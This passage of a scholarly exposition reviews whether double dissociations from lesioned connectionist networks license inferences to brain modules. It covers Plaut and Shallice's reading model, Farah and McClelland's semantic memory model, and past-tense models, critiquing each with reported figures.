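|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.6 | 69.0 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| 10% | 75.0 | 50.8 | 91.2 | 87.0 |
| 20% | 52.7 | 25.4 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| 30% | 38.3 | 16.1 | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 4.4 | 43.5 | 56.4 |
| 70% | 7.4 | 1.5 | 28.4 | 42.7 |

Cutting connections between the letters and the hidden layer impairs the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones at every severity. Cutting connections in the next stage of the direct pathway, from the hidden layer to meaning, has the same effect. With 10 per cent of those connections removed, the network reads 54.8 per cent of concrete words and 26.6 per cent of abstract ones.

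Cutting connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units had little effect on how well the network read abstract words relative to concrete ones until about half the connections were gone. Abstract words then had an advantage of 13 or 14 percentage points. Severe lesions to the connections back from the clean-up units to the meaning units gave abstract words a smaller advantage of 8 or 9 points. Plaut and Shallice had not expected this reversal, but it was statistically reliable for both sets of connections. Lesions to the feedback connections from the meaning units to the hidden layer favoured neither kind of word.

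On average, the two lesions produce a crossover. The network reads 52.7 per cent of concrete words and 25.4 per cent of abstract words after losing 20 per cent of its letter-to-hidden connections, compared with 28.4 and 42.7 per cent after losing 70 per cent of its connections to the clean-up units. Its overall accuracy is similar, at 39 and 36 per cent. Since the undamaged network reads every word, the three conditions also form a reversed association. A researcher who applied the safeguards against resource artefacts could therefore still have inferred two modules.

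The network fits CAV better than PW. With half of the connections to the clean-up units removed, it reads 43.5 per cent of concrete words and 56.4 per cent of abstract words, compared with CAV's 36 and 55 per cent. CAV's reading was also very poor at first, and he did better with abstract words when matching spoken words to pictures, which suggests severe damage to the system for meaning. PW's two scores differ by 54 points, but the largest average difference in the network was 28.

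The network's errors fit those of the patients. After lesions to the direct pathway, the network often read an abstract word as its concrete partner, for example "tact" as "tart". Such errors made up 15.6 per cent of the total, and errors in the opposite direction made up 3.9 per cent. After lesions to the clean-up pathway, the figures were zero and 23.8 per cent. In two deep dyslexics, 88 and 73 per cent of the responses in visual errors were more concrete than the printed word. For CAV, 63 per cent were more abstract. Plaut and Shallice did not build this pattern into the network directly, so it is better evidence for their account than the scores alone.

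### Why abstract words depend more on the direct pathway

A division of labour that arose in training explains this result. A concrete word has about four times as many active features as an abstract word, so it affects the clean-up units more strongly, and they contribute more to reading it. If damage to the direct pathway makes the first pattern for a concrete word inaccurate, the clean-up units can often correct it. Abstract words get less of this correction and depend more on the direct pathway producing an accurate first pattern.

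This also explains why the reversal appears only when the clean-up loop is badly damaged. Mild damage removes some of the help that concrete words receive and some of the little help that abstract words receive, and the two losses roughly balance. Severe damage removes most of the help, so the network can no longer read many concrete words, but the direct pathway can still read many abstract words.

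Plaut and Shallice tested this explanation in the undamaged network. If abstract words rely on the direct pathway, activity before clean-up should reflect meaning more closely for abstract words than for concrete ones, but they found that it did so more closely for concrete words. They also found that, after the network had settled, most clean-up units were close to 0 or 1 for concrete words but tended to stay near 0.5 for abstract words. A unit has a value of 0.5 when its inputs are weak or cancel out. A clean-up unit that stays near this value for every abstract word cannot help to tell one abstract word from another.

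The second result supports their explanation, but the first is a reason for some caution, because they had expected the division of labour to show up in two ways and found only one. Disconnecting the clean-up units entirely and seeing which words the network could still read would have tested the explanation directly. The lesions that removed 70 per cent of the connections come closest to that test.

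The network's double dissociation is a complementary resource artefact, like the one in the earlier calculation with components a and b. All activity from the letters passes through the hidden layer, so cutting every letter-to-hidden connection would make every word unreadable, concrete or abstract. Abstract words therefore do not rely on any component that concrete words can do without, contrary to half of the standard conclusion. The other half, that concrete words rely on some component that abstract words do not need, is closer to the truth but a matter of degree. Even with 70 per cent of the connections to the clean-up units gone, the network reads more than a quarter of the concrete words.

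Plaut and Shallice made concrete and abstract words different, so a sceptic could say that they got out what they had put in. In 1991 they answered this objection with "yes, but not simply". They had an independent reason for the difference, they made sure that the undamaged network read both kinds of word equally well, and they had no direct control over what damage would do. They also did not assign any part of the network to either kind of word, which is what matters for the inference to modules. A defender of separate modules also has to suppose that concrete and abstract words differ in some way, since otherwise the brain would have no basis for sending them to different places.

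### Lesions of equal severity with different results

The figures in the table are averages over 50 lesions, but a neuropsychologist who studies one patient sees the result of only one lesion. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, therefore examined the distribution of results from individual lesions to this network that were "quantitatively equivalent". Such lesions remove the same share of the same set of connections and differ only in which connections they happen to remove.

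Most lesions between the letters and the hidden layer impaired abstract words more than concrete words, while most lesions between meaning and the clean-up units impaired concrete words more. The results varied, however, and some lesions at each place had the opposite effect.

Two identical copies of the network can therefore show a double dissociation after equally severe damage to the same set of connections. Someone who saw only the two sets of scores could not tell where the damage was, and would be wrong to conclude that the two copies had lost different components. Plaut concluded that this raises specific concerns about interpreting single-case studies.

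The small word list helps to explain the variation. There are only 20 words of each kind, so each word accounts for five percentage points. After the most severe clean-up lesions, the average advantage of 14 points for abstract words amounts to less than three words, and a lesion that spoils a few more abstract words than usual can reverse it. The network also has only 10 hidden units and 10 clean-up units, so losing a few connections can have a large effect. Some of the variation may therefore be an artefact of the small scale, and Bullinaria and Chater's work with larger networks gives more reason to suspect this. The difference between the averages for the two lesion sites is less likely to be an artefact, because it follows from how strongly the two kinds of word engage the clean-up units.

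There is nevertheless a serious argument for single-case studies. As Davies explains, Caramazza held that averaging the scores of several patients is meaningless unless they all have the same damage in every respect that matters to the theory. Researchers cannot assume this in advance, even for patients with the same diagnosis.

Plaut later argued for case series, which avoid this problem. In a case series, researchers give the same tests to many patients and keep each patient's scores separate. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies*, say that all three of them had published single-case studies but would now probably do so only if they could not find a second patient. Patients still vary when a researcher studies only one, but the researcher cannot estimate by how much. They recommend comparing two contrasting series to check that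 the difference between the groups is much larger than the variation within each.

A few striking patients can give a misleading picture of a disorder. An earlier study had linked Broca's aphasia, a disorder of speech, to being better at the past tenses of irregular verbs than of regular ones. Researchers who wanted to study people with this pattern screened 50 people diagnosed with Broca's aphasia and found it in only 10.

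Fifty lesions at each site in the network are enough to show that damage to the direct pathway tends to impair the reading of abstract words, while severe damage to the clean-up pathway tends to impair the reading of concrete ones. A single lesion at each site might show the opposite. Many deep dyslexics resemble PW, so researchers can study a series of them, but CAV was the only known patient of his kind when Plaut and Shallice wrote. There should be others like him among patients with similar injuries if his reading reflects the typical effect of severe damage to the clean-up pathway, but there may be very few if he is an unusual result of damage that normally has the opposite effect.

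### A network without a hidden layer

Plaut's network had several layers among which it could divide the work. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, asked whether a simpler network would do the same. Theirs has 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, with no hidden layer and no separate clean-up units. Every meaning unit also connects to every other meaning unit, so these units can do the clean-up themselves. After the letters are presented, activity cycles through the network ten times.

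Malharin and colleagues trained ten networks, each from different random starting weights, on 80 words that included all 40 of Plaut and Shallice's. Sixty were concrete and 20 abstract, and the concrete words again had more features. The networks learned the concrete words faster, but after 25 passes through the list they were about equally good at both kinds, and the researchers chose this point for the lesions. They made ten copies of each network, for a total of 100 simulated patients. In each one they disabled 10 to 80 per cent of the connections, in steps of 10, either between letters and meaning or among the meaning units.

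They didn't count correct answers. They measured the distance between the pattern that the network produced and the correct pattern:

distance = √ Σᵢ (outputᵢ − targetᵢ)²

A larger distance means worse performance. They then plotted each simulated patient's average distance for abstract words against its average for concrete words. A patient equally bad at both falls on the diagonal, and patients with opposite deficits fall on opposite sides of it.

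After damage to the letter-to-meaning connections, most of the simulated patients were worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage some were worse at concrete words. Which of the ten original networks a patient came from made no obvious difference. After damage among the meaning units, all the patients were worse at concrete words, apart from a few borderline cases at low levels of damage. Malharin and colleagues conclude that the first result is a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections, and that the second shows a division of labour. They tentatively suggest that concrete words share so many features that the network needs the connections among the meaning units to distinguish them.

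It is doubtful that the first result is a double dissociation. All the deficits are disproportionate impairments, in which reading is worse for both kinds of word but more so for one. Neuropsychologists often accept such cases, and Malharin and colleagues argue that one patient on each side of the line is enough. But this criterion doesn't require a crossover or set a minimum distance from the line. Patients A and B in the earlier table would also fall on opposite sides of the line, even though their injuries differed only in severity.

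Malharin and colleagues also observe that no simulated patient differed greatly from the others at the same level of damage, whereas PW and CAV attracted attention because they were so different. When 100 similar points lie close to a line, some will probably fall on the far side of it by chance. Chance particularly affects the averages for abstract words because they come from only 20 words. If individual words vary equally in both groups, an average over 20 words fluctuates about 1.7 times as much as an average over 60. Requiring a statistically significant difference, as Crawford and colleagues do, would be a better test than the line.

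The distance measure can exaggerate deficits for concrete words, a problem that Plaut and Shallice had avoided by giving their network a way to pronounce words. If damage silenced all the meaning units, the distance from the correct pattern would be the square root of the number of features that should have been active. With Plaut and Shallice's averages, this is about 4.3 for a concrete word and 2.2 for an abstract one, so a network that had lost all meaning would seem to have a selective deficit for concrete words. Real lesions need not silence the meaning units, so the size of this bias is unknown, but it could account for part of the concrete deficit after damage among the meaning units. It cannot explain why damage to the letter-to-meaning connections usually impaired abstract words more, because it works in the opposite direction.

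The network's small scale may also matter. It has a separate unit for each letter in each position, so a four-letter word activates only four letter units, and each meaning unit receives only four active connections from them. If a lesion removes 10 per cent of these connections at random, a given meaning unit has a 34 per cent chance of losing at least one of its four. The results should therefore scatter widely, because they depend largely on which connections the lesion happens to remove. Each meaning unit receives connections from 112 others, which may be why Malharin and colleagues saw less scatter after damage among the meaning units.

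The difference between the two lesion sites is their better supported finding. Their network had no hidden layer or separate clean-up units, yet its two sets of connections still came to differ in their importance for the two kinds of word, in the same directions as in Plaut's network. Their evidence that damage to one set of connections can produce both deficits is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

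### Whether the lesion sites are modules

If the direct pathway and the clean-up loop are modules, the network is not a counterexample to inferring modules from double dissociations. Bullinaria comes close to making this objection. He accepts that the two sites are not conventional modules, but he is not surprised that damaging two parts that contribute unequally to two kinds of word produces opposite dissociations. He thinks the only disagreement is over whether to call these parts modules. He had a reason to want this resolution, because he and Chater had concluded that large networks without modules produce only single dissociations, and Plaut's result seemed to contradict them.

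The objection has some force. Plaut and Shallice set up the clean-up units as a separate group, with their own connections, before training began. That makes the group a module in the anatomical sense. After training, it also meets the weakest definition of a module, which requires only specialisation. Malharin and colleagues describe the specialised connections among their meaning units as both a division of labour and "partial modularity".

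Plaut meant "module" in a different sense. In 1995 he was arguing against the view that the mind consists of encapsulated components, each dedicated to a particular cognitive function. The clean-up loop is not encapsulated, because it constantly exchanges signals with all the meaning units, and neither it nor the direct pathway is dedicated to one kind of word. He wrote that the specialisation behind the double dissociation is "not transparently related to the network's structure". A diagram of the network shows the clean-up loop, but not that abstract words will rely on it less. That difference results from how many features each word has and what the network learned.

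Plaut (2003), in *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, asks what a functional architecture is. The traditional answer was a set of separate components connected by pathways, where each component has its own function or type of information. A component in this sense must be a distinguishable part with a function that the theorist can name, usually after the task that the patient fails.

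A researcher who knew only the scores after the two lesions to Plaut's network would wrongly infer that it has one component for concrete words and another for abstract words. Both kinds of word use a pathway that produces a rough meaning and a loop that improves it. McClelland and Lupyan similarly describe such networks as single integrated systems in which different categories of item depend more on different parts.

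Bullinaria's point and Plaut's are therefore compatible. Averaged over many lesions, the double dissociation between the two lesion sites correctly indicates that the network has at least two parts that differ in how much they matter to each kind of word, but it does not show what either part does. Working that out required a theory of how the network settles and data on the activity of its clean-up units, neither of which a neuropsychologist can get from reading scores.

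Calling the two sites modules also does not explain the lesions that went against the trend. When damage to one set of connections impairs concrete words in one copy of a network and abstract words in another, the two deficits cannot come from different sites. Explaining them by modules would require treating two random and probably overlapping selections of connections as the modules, and those selections exist only because of the lesions. It would be more reasonable to attribute the exceptions to the small size of the network, which experiments could test.

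## Damage to networks of word meaning and verb inflection

Plaut and Shallice lesioned two stages of a single process. Other modellers divided their networks by the kind of information the units carry, such as what things look like or how words sound, and a few did not divide them at all. Damaging these networks produced deficits that followed categories the modellers had not built in.

### Patients who lose living things or artefacts

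The patients JBR and SBY had recovered from herpes encephalitis, which had damaged both temporal lobes. JBR could identify 90 per cent of non-living things from coloured pictures but only 6 per cent of living things. SBY identified 75 per cent of the non-living things and none of the living ones. They had the same difficulty defining things from their spoken names. JBR defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers" but could say nothing about a parrot, and SBY defined a wasp as a "bird that flies".

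Two other patients, VER and YOT, showed the reverse after large strokes in the left hemisphere. When asked to point to the picture matching a spoken word, VER was right for 86 per cent of animals and 63 per cent of objects, and YOT for 86 and 67 per cent. *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991) takes all these scores from earlier reports by Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues.

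The four patients did not all take the same test, and picking a picture from a set is easier than naming one. VER had the easier test, which may explain part of VER's lead over JBR on living things but cannot explain JBR's lead on objects, so the two patients probably do form a crossover. Published cases like JBR outnumber those like VER by more than three to one, and nearly half of them follow herpes encephalitis.

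JBR and SBY had trouble with gemstones and fabrics as well as living things, and one of the stroke patients still knew about bridges and windmills. These patterns are hard to explain if the brain has one store of knowledge for living things and another for artefacts. Warrington and her colleagues therefore suggested that the brain separates knowledge of how things look from knowledge of what they are for. People tell a leopard from similar animals mainly by its appearance, and a desk from other furniture mainly by its function. An injury to visual knowledge would then affect living things most, and might affect fabrics too.

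This hypothesis seems to predict that patients like JBR still know what living things do, but many of these patients have lost some of that knowledge. One patient could identify only 58 per cent of animals from descriptions that left out their appearance, such as "king of the jungle". Another had difficulty saying which animal provides wool.

### A network divided into looks and uses

Farah and McClelland first checked whether living and non-living things differ in the way Warrington had proposed. They gave 42 students dictionary definitions of both. Half of the students underlined every word about a thing's appearance, and the other half every word about what it does or is for. Visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones for both kinds of thing, but by much more for living things. Living things had an average of 2.68 visual and 0.35 functional descriptions each, a ratio of 7.7 to 1.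 Non-living things had 1.57 and 1.11, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.

The overall ratio of visual to functional meaning was about 3 to 1, so Farah and McClelland gave their network 60 units for visual meaning and 20 for functional meaning. Another 24 units represented names and 24 represented pictures. Connections ran in both directions within and between these groups, except that names and pictures had no direct connection. The network could therefore name a picture only through the meaning units.

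The ten living and ten non-living things were random patterns. Living things used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional meaning units, and non-living things used 9.4 and 6.7. The model is therefore structured by modality, meaning the type of information, and not by category. Every item uses both visual and functional units.

Farah and McClelland trained the network to produce each item's name and meaning from its picture, and its picture and meaning from its name. After each pass through the items, they shrank every weight by 2 per cent, which keeps single connections from becoming very strong and makes the network rely on many of them. Then they destroyed a randomly chosen share of the visual or the functional units, five times at each level of severity. They counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19. The table gives the percentage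 of correct answers.

| Units destroyed | Visual lesion: living | Visual lesion: non-living | Functional lesion: living | Functional lesion: non-living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 86 | 91 | 100 | 93 |
| 60% | 70 | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| 80% | 22 | 80 | 100 | 87 |
| 99% | 5 | 73 | 100 | 73 |

Visual lesions impair the network's performance on living things far more than on non-living things, and functional lesions impair it only on non-living things. A lesion that removes 60 per cent of the visual units forms a crossover with the most severe functional lesion. The network scores 70 per cent on living things and 88 per cent on non-living things after the visual lesion, and 100 and 73 per cent after the functional one. Together with the undamaged network's scores, these results also form a reversed association. The most severe visual lesion does not form a crossover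 with the most severe functional lesion, because the network scores 73 per cent on non-living things after either one.

Asakawa and Kyoya (2013), in *Hopfield neural network model for explaining double dissociation in semantic memory impairment*, objected that this result was obvious without a simulation, because if living things depend more on visual units, destroying those units must impair knowledge of them more. In their own simulation, the relative size of the groups of units affected performance more than the structure of the items did. They asked for better evidence that Farah and McClelland's ratio was right.

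The first objection is largely fair for the lesion results in the table. As for the second, Farah and McClelland had already tried a version with 40 units of each type, in which non-living things used about twice as many functional as visual units, and got deficits in the same directions. The directions therefore do not depend on having three times as many visual as functional units, but they do depend on living and non-living things having different mixtures of features.

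### Why functional knowledge goes too

The network's more surprising behaviour concerns the functional knowledge that patients like JBR had lost. Farah and McClelland destroyed only visual units and then looked at the functional units, which were all intact. They measured how well the activity of those units matched the correct pattern:

match = Σᵢ outputᵢ · targetᵢ

They scaled this sum so that the undamaged network scored 1. With 80 per cent of the visual units removed, the network scored 0.84 for non-living things and 0.70 for living things. With 99 per cent removed, it scored 0.81 and 0.65.

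Units in this network keep each other active. When the network receives a picture, each meaning unit gets input from both the picture and the item's other meaning units. A living thing has about 16 visual units and 2 functional ones, so the functional units get most of their support from visual units. When the visual units are gone, the functional units survive but receive too little input to reach their proper activity. Farah and McClelland call the necessary support a "critical mass". A non-living thing has more functional units, which can support one another.

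Someone who assumed that undamaged components keep working as before would have inferred that the lesion had destroyed functional knowledge of animals. They might easily have gone on to posit a store for all knowledge of living things. Farah later used this simulation to argue against the assumption about undamaged components.

The comparison with patients is less exact than the agreement suggests. The students counted as functional only what a thing does or is for, whereas researchers tested patients' non-visual knowledge with questions such as whether an animal lives in Italy or the desert. Counting such facts would raise the non-visual share for living things and weaken the effect. Farah and McClelland also acknowledge that matching patterns of activity is very different from answering questions.

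The same network also reproduces a more unusual deficit. Rosaleen McCarthy and Warrington described a patient who identified 94 per cent of living things from pictures but only 33 per cent from their spoken names. For non-living things, he identified 98 per cent from pictures and 89 per cent from names. When he heard the word "rhinoceros", he knew only that it was an animal, but when he saw a picture of one, he knew that it was enormous and lived in Africa. McCarthy and Warrington suggested that the brain might keep separate stores of knowledge for each category and each way of reaching it.

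Farah and McClelland got a similar pattern by cutting connections from the name units to the visual meaning units. With 80 per cent of these connections gone, the network matched 30 per cent of the names of living things and 66 per cent of the names of non-living things to the right picture, but it still named every picture. When they cut the remaining connections, its score for the names of non-living things rose to 80 per cent. Those connections had been sending misleading signals, as the damaged route did in the network that modelled visual apraxia.

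This network has modules if "module" means a part with its own share of the work, as Coltheart used the word. In a way, the double dissociation reveals them. The network needs one group of units to identify non-living things but can identify living things without it. It relies heavily on another group to identify living things, though it can still identify most non-living things when that group is lost. As with Plaut's network, the scores show that there are two specialised parts but not what each is for.

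### When severity decides the direction

Farah and McClelland's explanation depends on injuries in two different places, which fits strokes and encephalitis. It fits Alzheimer's disease less well, because Alzheimer's causes widespread, patchy damage but sometimes produces category deficits in either direction. Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues (1997) proposed that these deficits reflect different points in the progression of the disease. A year later, Devlin, Gonnerman, Andersen and Seidenberg tested the idea in a network. They arranged its units by type of feature, so that a local lesion could damage one type more than another, but not by category.

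The explanation depends on which features occur together. Birds typically have wings, a beak and feathers, so a network that learns about birds develops strong connections among the units for these features. If a lesion removes one unit's normal input, the others can restore its activity. Distinctive features separate a thing from similar ones, as stripes separate a zebra from a horse. Living things have more features that occur together than artefacts do.

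Mild damage affects artefacts slightly more than living things, because an artefact's features are linked to fewer others that can restore them. As the damage spreads, artefacts continue to fail one by one. Living things are preserved for longer. Eventually, though, too few of their linked features remain to support the others, and many living things fail at about the same time, which turns the patient's small deficit for artefacts into a large one for living things.

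A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a lone feature works only if its unit survives, while a group of nine linked features works if at least five of its units survive. If 80 per cent of units survive, the lone feature has an 80 per cent chance of working and the group has a 98 per cent chance. If 30 per cent survive, the chances are 30 per cent for the lone feature and 10 per cent for the group. The group does better under mild damage and worse under severe damage, although both lose units through the same random process.

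For widespread damage, this is a resource artefact, so the patient with more damage should be worse at both categories. Widespread damage can therefore explain opposite deficits in two Alzheimer's patients if one is much more severely ill than the other, but it cannot explain a crossover like that of JBR and VER. Devlin and colleagues could still explain such a crossover through local damage to different types of feature, but that explanation is close to Farah and McClelland's. They also attribute some of the differences between patients to where the random damage happens to fall.

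### The opposite prediction

In 2000, Lorraine Tyler and colleagues predicted the opposite course from the same factors. According to the entry for *conceptual structure account* in Loterre, a database of scientific terms, their theory holds that living things have many common features that are highly correlated, while inanimate objects have fewer but more distinctive features.

Tyler and colleagues focused on distinctive features. A tiger's stripes are not closely connected to anything else a tiger has or does, so little supports them when damage begins. A knife's blade is just as distinctive, but it is connected to cutting, and each helps to preserve the other. Mild damage should therefore remove the features that distinguish one animal from another and leave knowledge of artefacts comparatively intact. Very severe damage leaves only features that many living things share and that strongly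 support each other. The patient may then do better with living things than with artefacts, at least on tests that do not require telling similar animals apart.

The two theories disagree because identifying an item requires both kinds of feature. Devlin and colleagues emphasise that shared features protect living things early on, while Tyler emphasises that shared features are not enough to identify a tiger. A simulation alone cannot settle which effect is stronger, because the answer depends on how many features the modeller gives each item and on what the test requires.

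The patients' definitions support Tyler's theory on one point. SBY defined a duck as "an animal", and JBR defined a daffodil as "plant" and a snail as "an insect animal", so both patients had kept shared information but lost distinctive information. Tyler and Helen Moss also followed a patient, ES, whose difficulty with artefacts emerged only as a progressive brain disease advanced, as their theory predicts. Devlin and colleagues report that their own predictions are consistent with existing data from patients with Alzheimer's disease. But when Peter Garrard and colleagues compared Alzheimer's patients at different stages in 1998, they found no relation between the severity of the disease and the direction of the deficit.

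Semantic dementia is a problem for both theories. In this disease, the front part of the temporal lobes wastes away, and patients gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. If severity determined the direction of the deficit, patients should show first one category deficit and then the other as the disease progresses. Yet among 30 patients who took carefully controlled tests, only one was clearly worse at living things than at artefacts. Where the data show any order, it tends to be Tyler's, but severity alone seems to explain few of the known cases, and the place or kind of injury probably matters more.

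### Past tenses without a rule

Regular English verbs add "-ed" to form the past tense, as in "looked", and speakers readily do the same with invented verbs, turning "wug" into "wugged". Speakers must learn the past tenses of irregular verbs such as "take" one at a time. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the neuroscientist Michael Ullman hold that speakers use two mechanisms, a memory that stores "took" and a grammatical rule that produces "looked" and "wugged" whenever memory supplies no past tense.

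Two patients each seem to have lost a different mechanism for producing past tenses. FCL, whose speech was halting and ungrammatical after damage towards the front of the left hemisphere, correctly produced 69 per cent of irregular past tenses but only 20 per cent of regular ones. JLU, who spoke fluently but struggled to find words after damage farther back, produced 63 per cent of irregular past tenses and 90 per cent of regular ones. JLU also produced forms like "digged", as one would expect from someone who has kept the "-ed" rule but lost the stored word "dug".

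The crossover in these scores is weaker than it appears. JLU was far better than FCL at regular verbs, but FCL was only six points better at irregular verbs. If that lead is due to chance, damage to a single resource could explain both patients' scores.

Joanisse and Seidenberg (1999), in *Impairments in verb morphology after brain injury*, looked for an explanation that didn't involve a rule. They focused on the contrast between irregular and invented verbs, on which patients also differ. Their network had units for input speech sounds, units for output speech sounds and units that they called semantic. It learned to produce a verb's meaning from its sound and its sound from its meaning, to repeat verbs, and to turn present tenses into past tenses. The same network processed all verbs, and no part of it contained a rule for adding "-ed".

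Damage to the semantic units mainly impaired irregular verbs, while damage to the units for sound mainly impaired invented ones. To produce "took", the network must override the pattern that most similar-sounding verbs follow, and the verb's meaning helps by identifying which verb it is. An invented verb has no meaning, so the network can form its past tense only from its resemblance in sound to verbs it has already learned. Damage to the sound units makes that resemblance unreliable. Joanisse later summarised the theory as one type of mechanism spread over several regions of the brain.

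### The reply from two mechanisms

Pinker and Ullman replied in 2002 that this model supports their theory. They pointed out that Joanisse and Seidenberg had to damage two distinct subsystems to get two deficits. The semantic subsystem also had no information about meaning. It had one unit for each verb, so "walk" was no closer to "run" than to "think". Pinker and Ullman called this subsystem a lexicon, a store of individual words, and they would expect damage to it to impair irregular verbs.

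They also argued that the model does not fit the patients. Damage to the sound units consistently impaired performance on invented verbs, but it made real regular verbs no harder than irregular ones, whereas FCL found real regular verbs much harder. The model also ties difficulty with irregular verbs to a loss of meaning, but Michele Miozzo had described a patient who had trouble with irregular verbs but not regular ones, and who could access the meanings of words but often not their forms.

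The point about the lexicon is strong. A theory of stored words requires components like a unit that stands for a single verb, and what the simulation supports should not depend on what that unit is called. But the reply defends only half of the two-mechanism theory, because the network still produces regular past tenses without a rule, and its other subsystem, which handles sounds, is not a rule.

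Connectionists have another explanation for FCL's pattern, which is that regular past tenses are often harder to hear and say. "Liked", for example, ends in a cluster of consonants, and "took" does not. Ullman's group later tested 20 people with aphasia, a disorder of language after brain injury, and still found both patterns after allowing for such differences. However, *Broca's area and inflectional morphology* reports that most of its German- and Dutch-speaking patients had selective deficits for irregular verbs and none had one for regular verbs, although they had Broca's aphasia, which supposedly damages the rule. It also describes a network with a single mechanism in which damage throughout has the same effect. FCL's pattern may therefore depend on features of English, or on which patients the researchers happened to find.

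Evidence from larger groups of patients does support the link between meaning and irregular forms. In their exchange with Pinker and Ullman, McClelland and Patterson argued that the evidence as a whole favours a single connectionist system. *A single-system account of semantic and lexical deficits* (Dilkina, McClelland and Plaut, 2008) reports that people with semantic dementia usually have trouble with irregular past tenses and with reading irregular words. In 14 such patients, a score for knowledge of meaning correlated strongly with performance on unusual items in several language tests.

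One exception, patient EM, named only 34 per cent of pictures but read 98 per cent of words correctly. Dilkina and colleagues knew of six patients whose reading had survived in this way, while a single report described 48 whose reading had not. In one of the six, WLP, reading accuracy fell from 98 to 77 per cent over ten months.

Defenders of two systems can say that the disease usually destroys two neighbouring systems but occasionally spares one for a while. Dilkina and colleagues tried to explain five patients, including exceptions, with a single network. They varied how much it had been trained to read before the damage, how large its direct pathway from spelling to sound was, and where the damage was concentrated. They therefore dropped the assumption that all healthy minds are organised alike, since two people with the same injury can differ if one relied on meaning more than the other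 beforehand. The network could reproduce both the typical patients and the exceptions, in more than one way. This shows that a single system could account for these patients, but a model with three adjustable differences between people has a good chance of fitting five patients, so the fit is only modest evidence for this explanation.

Meaning has a smaller role in later models than Joanisse and Seidenberg gave it. Westermann and Jones (2021), in *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense*, compared patterns of activity in different parts of a network whose structure had developed as it learned. The parts responded differently to regular and irregular verbs because of a combination of how common the verbs were, how they related to other verbs and how complex their sounds were. Neither regularity itself nor meaning played a causal role. The model simulated brain imaging rather than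 injury, but it shows that a network can seem to be divided by category when the differences come from other properties that go with the categories.

### Specialised parts and impaired learning

The models of Farah and McClelland and of Joanisse and Seidenberg are counterexamples to one version of the inference to modules, because they show that two categories can break down separately in a network that has no component for either. They do not show that this can happen in a network without specialised parts, because the modellers decided before training which units would carry which kind of information, and they produced opposite deficits by damaging different kinds of units or connections. Devlin and colleagues' account of widespread damage needs no specialised region, but it gives only the weaker kind of double dissociation, without a crossover.

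McClelland and Lupyan came closer to removing the division altogether. Their ordinary three-layer network, when intact, learned every regular and irregular past tense in its list. When they removed 80 per cent of its connections before training, it learned 75 per cent of the regular verbs and 22 per cent of the irregular ones. They also trained the whole network with the regular ending deleted from 60 per cent of the examples, to imitate a child who often fails to hear it. The network then learned 38 per cent of the regular verbs and 97 per cent of the irregular ones.

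This is a large crossover from a network with no separate parts for meaning and sound, or for words and rules. But it comes from impaired learning, and only the first impairment was a lesion. The second network was undamaged but had learned from faulty examples. McClelland and Lupyan do not claim that it models any real child, and they expect real hearing problems to affect irregular verbs as well. Their result is a good reason to doubt inferences from developmental disorders to separate mechanisms. The corresponding test for adults who lose an ability is to train an undivided network fully, lesion it in many ways and see whether any two lesions produce a crossover.

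## Many random lesions to a single network

Plaut found that lesions of equal severity at one place in his network sometimes had opposite effects. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) used this kind of variation to explain double dissociations. They gave one undivided network the same amount of random damage more than a thousand times, and argued that the opposite deficits came from the tails of a bell curve.

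They were responding to claims like William Marslen-Wilson and Lorraine Tyler's. Marslen-Wilson and Tyler had reported two people with aphasia who performed differently on regular and irregular words, and took this as evidence that the two kinds of word depend on different types of mental computation.

### A network with no units for meaning

The network turned English nouns into plurals and verbs into past tenses. It had 130 input units, 200 hidden units and 160 output units. Of the input units, 128 represented the sounds of a one-syllable word, with 16 units for each of eight positions, and the other two specified whether to form a plural or a past tense. The output layer had two extra positions for the additional syllable in a word like "houses". Unlike Joanisse and Seidenberg's network, this one had no units for individual verbs, so no lesion could selectively damage a store of words.

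Juola and Plunkett trained the network on 2,280 nouns and 946 verbs, of which 26 nouns and 122 verbs were irregular. They began with 20 common words and gradually added rarer ones. They lesioned the network as soon as it had been trained on the whole list, when it correctly inflected 99 per cent of regular nouns, 97 per cent of regular verbs, 90 per cent of irregular verbs and 77 per cent of irregular nouns. They chose this point, when overall performance was worst, because they expected the network to be most sensitive to damage then. The effects of lesions might vary less in a more thoroughly trained network.

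Each of the 1,065 lesions removed a random 3 per cent of the connections. If every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, as is usual in such networks, there were 58,000 connections, each lesion removed about 1,740 of them, and two lesions typically had only about 50 in common. All the lesions were equally severe and drew from the entire network, so they differed only in which connections they removed.

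Juola and Plunkett expressed each score as a percentage of the undamaged network's score on the same class of words. Some damaged copies scored above 100 per cent because a lesion sometimes removed the cause of a mistake that the undamaged network made.

### Pairs at opposite corners

The scores on regular verbs form a skewed bell curve. Most lesions did moderate harm, while some did little and others did a great deal. Scores on irregular nouns form a similar curve with a different average.

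Juola and Plunkett then made a plot for each of the six pairs of the four word classes. Each point was a lesion, with its score on one class on the horizontal axis and its score on the other on the vertical axis. The two scores generally rose and fell together, but only loosely. A lesion in the upper left corner of a plot spared one class and impaired the other, while a lesion in the lower right corner did the reverse. Any lesion from one of these corners forms a double dissociation with any lesion from the other, and such pairs are easy to find in five of the six plots.

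The sixth plot compares regular with irregular verbs, and its extreme lower right corner is nearly empty. Very few lesions left irregular verbs in good condition while badly impairing regular ones, which is the pattern seen in the patient FCL. Juola and Plunkett respond that some less extreme lesions did leave the network "significantly" better at irregular verbs, but they put that word in quotation marks themselves and report no statistical test. Their simulation is therefore weakest on the contrast that mattered most in the debate about rules.

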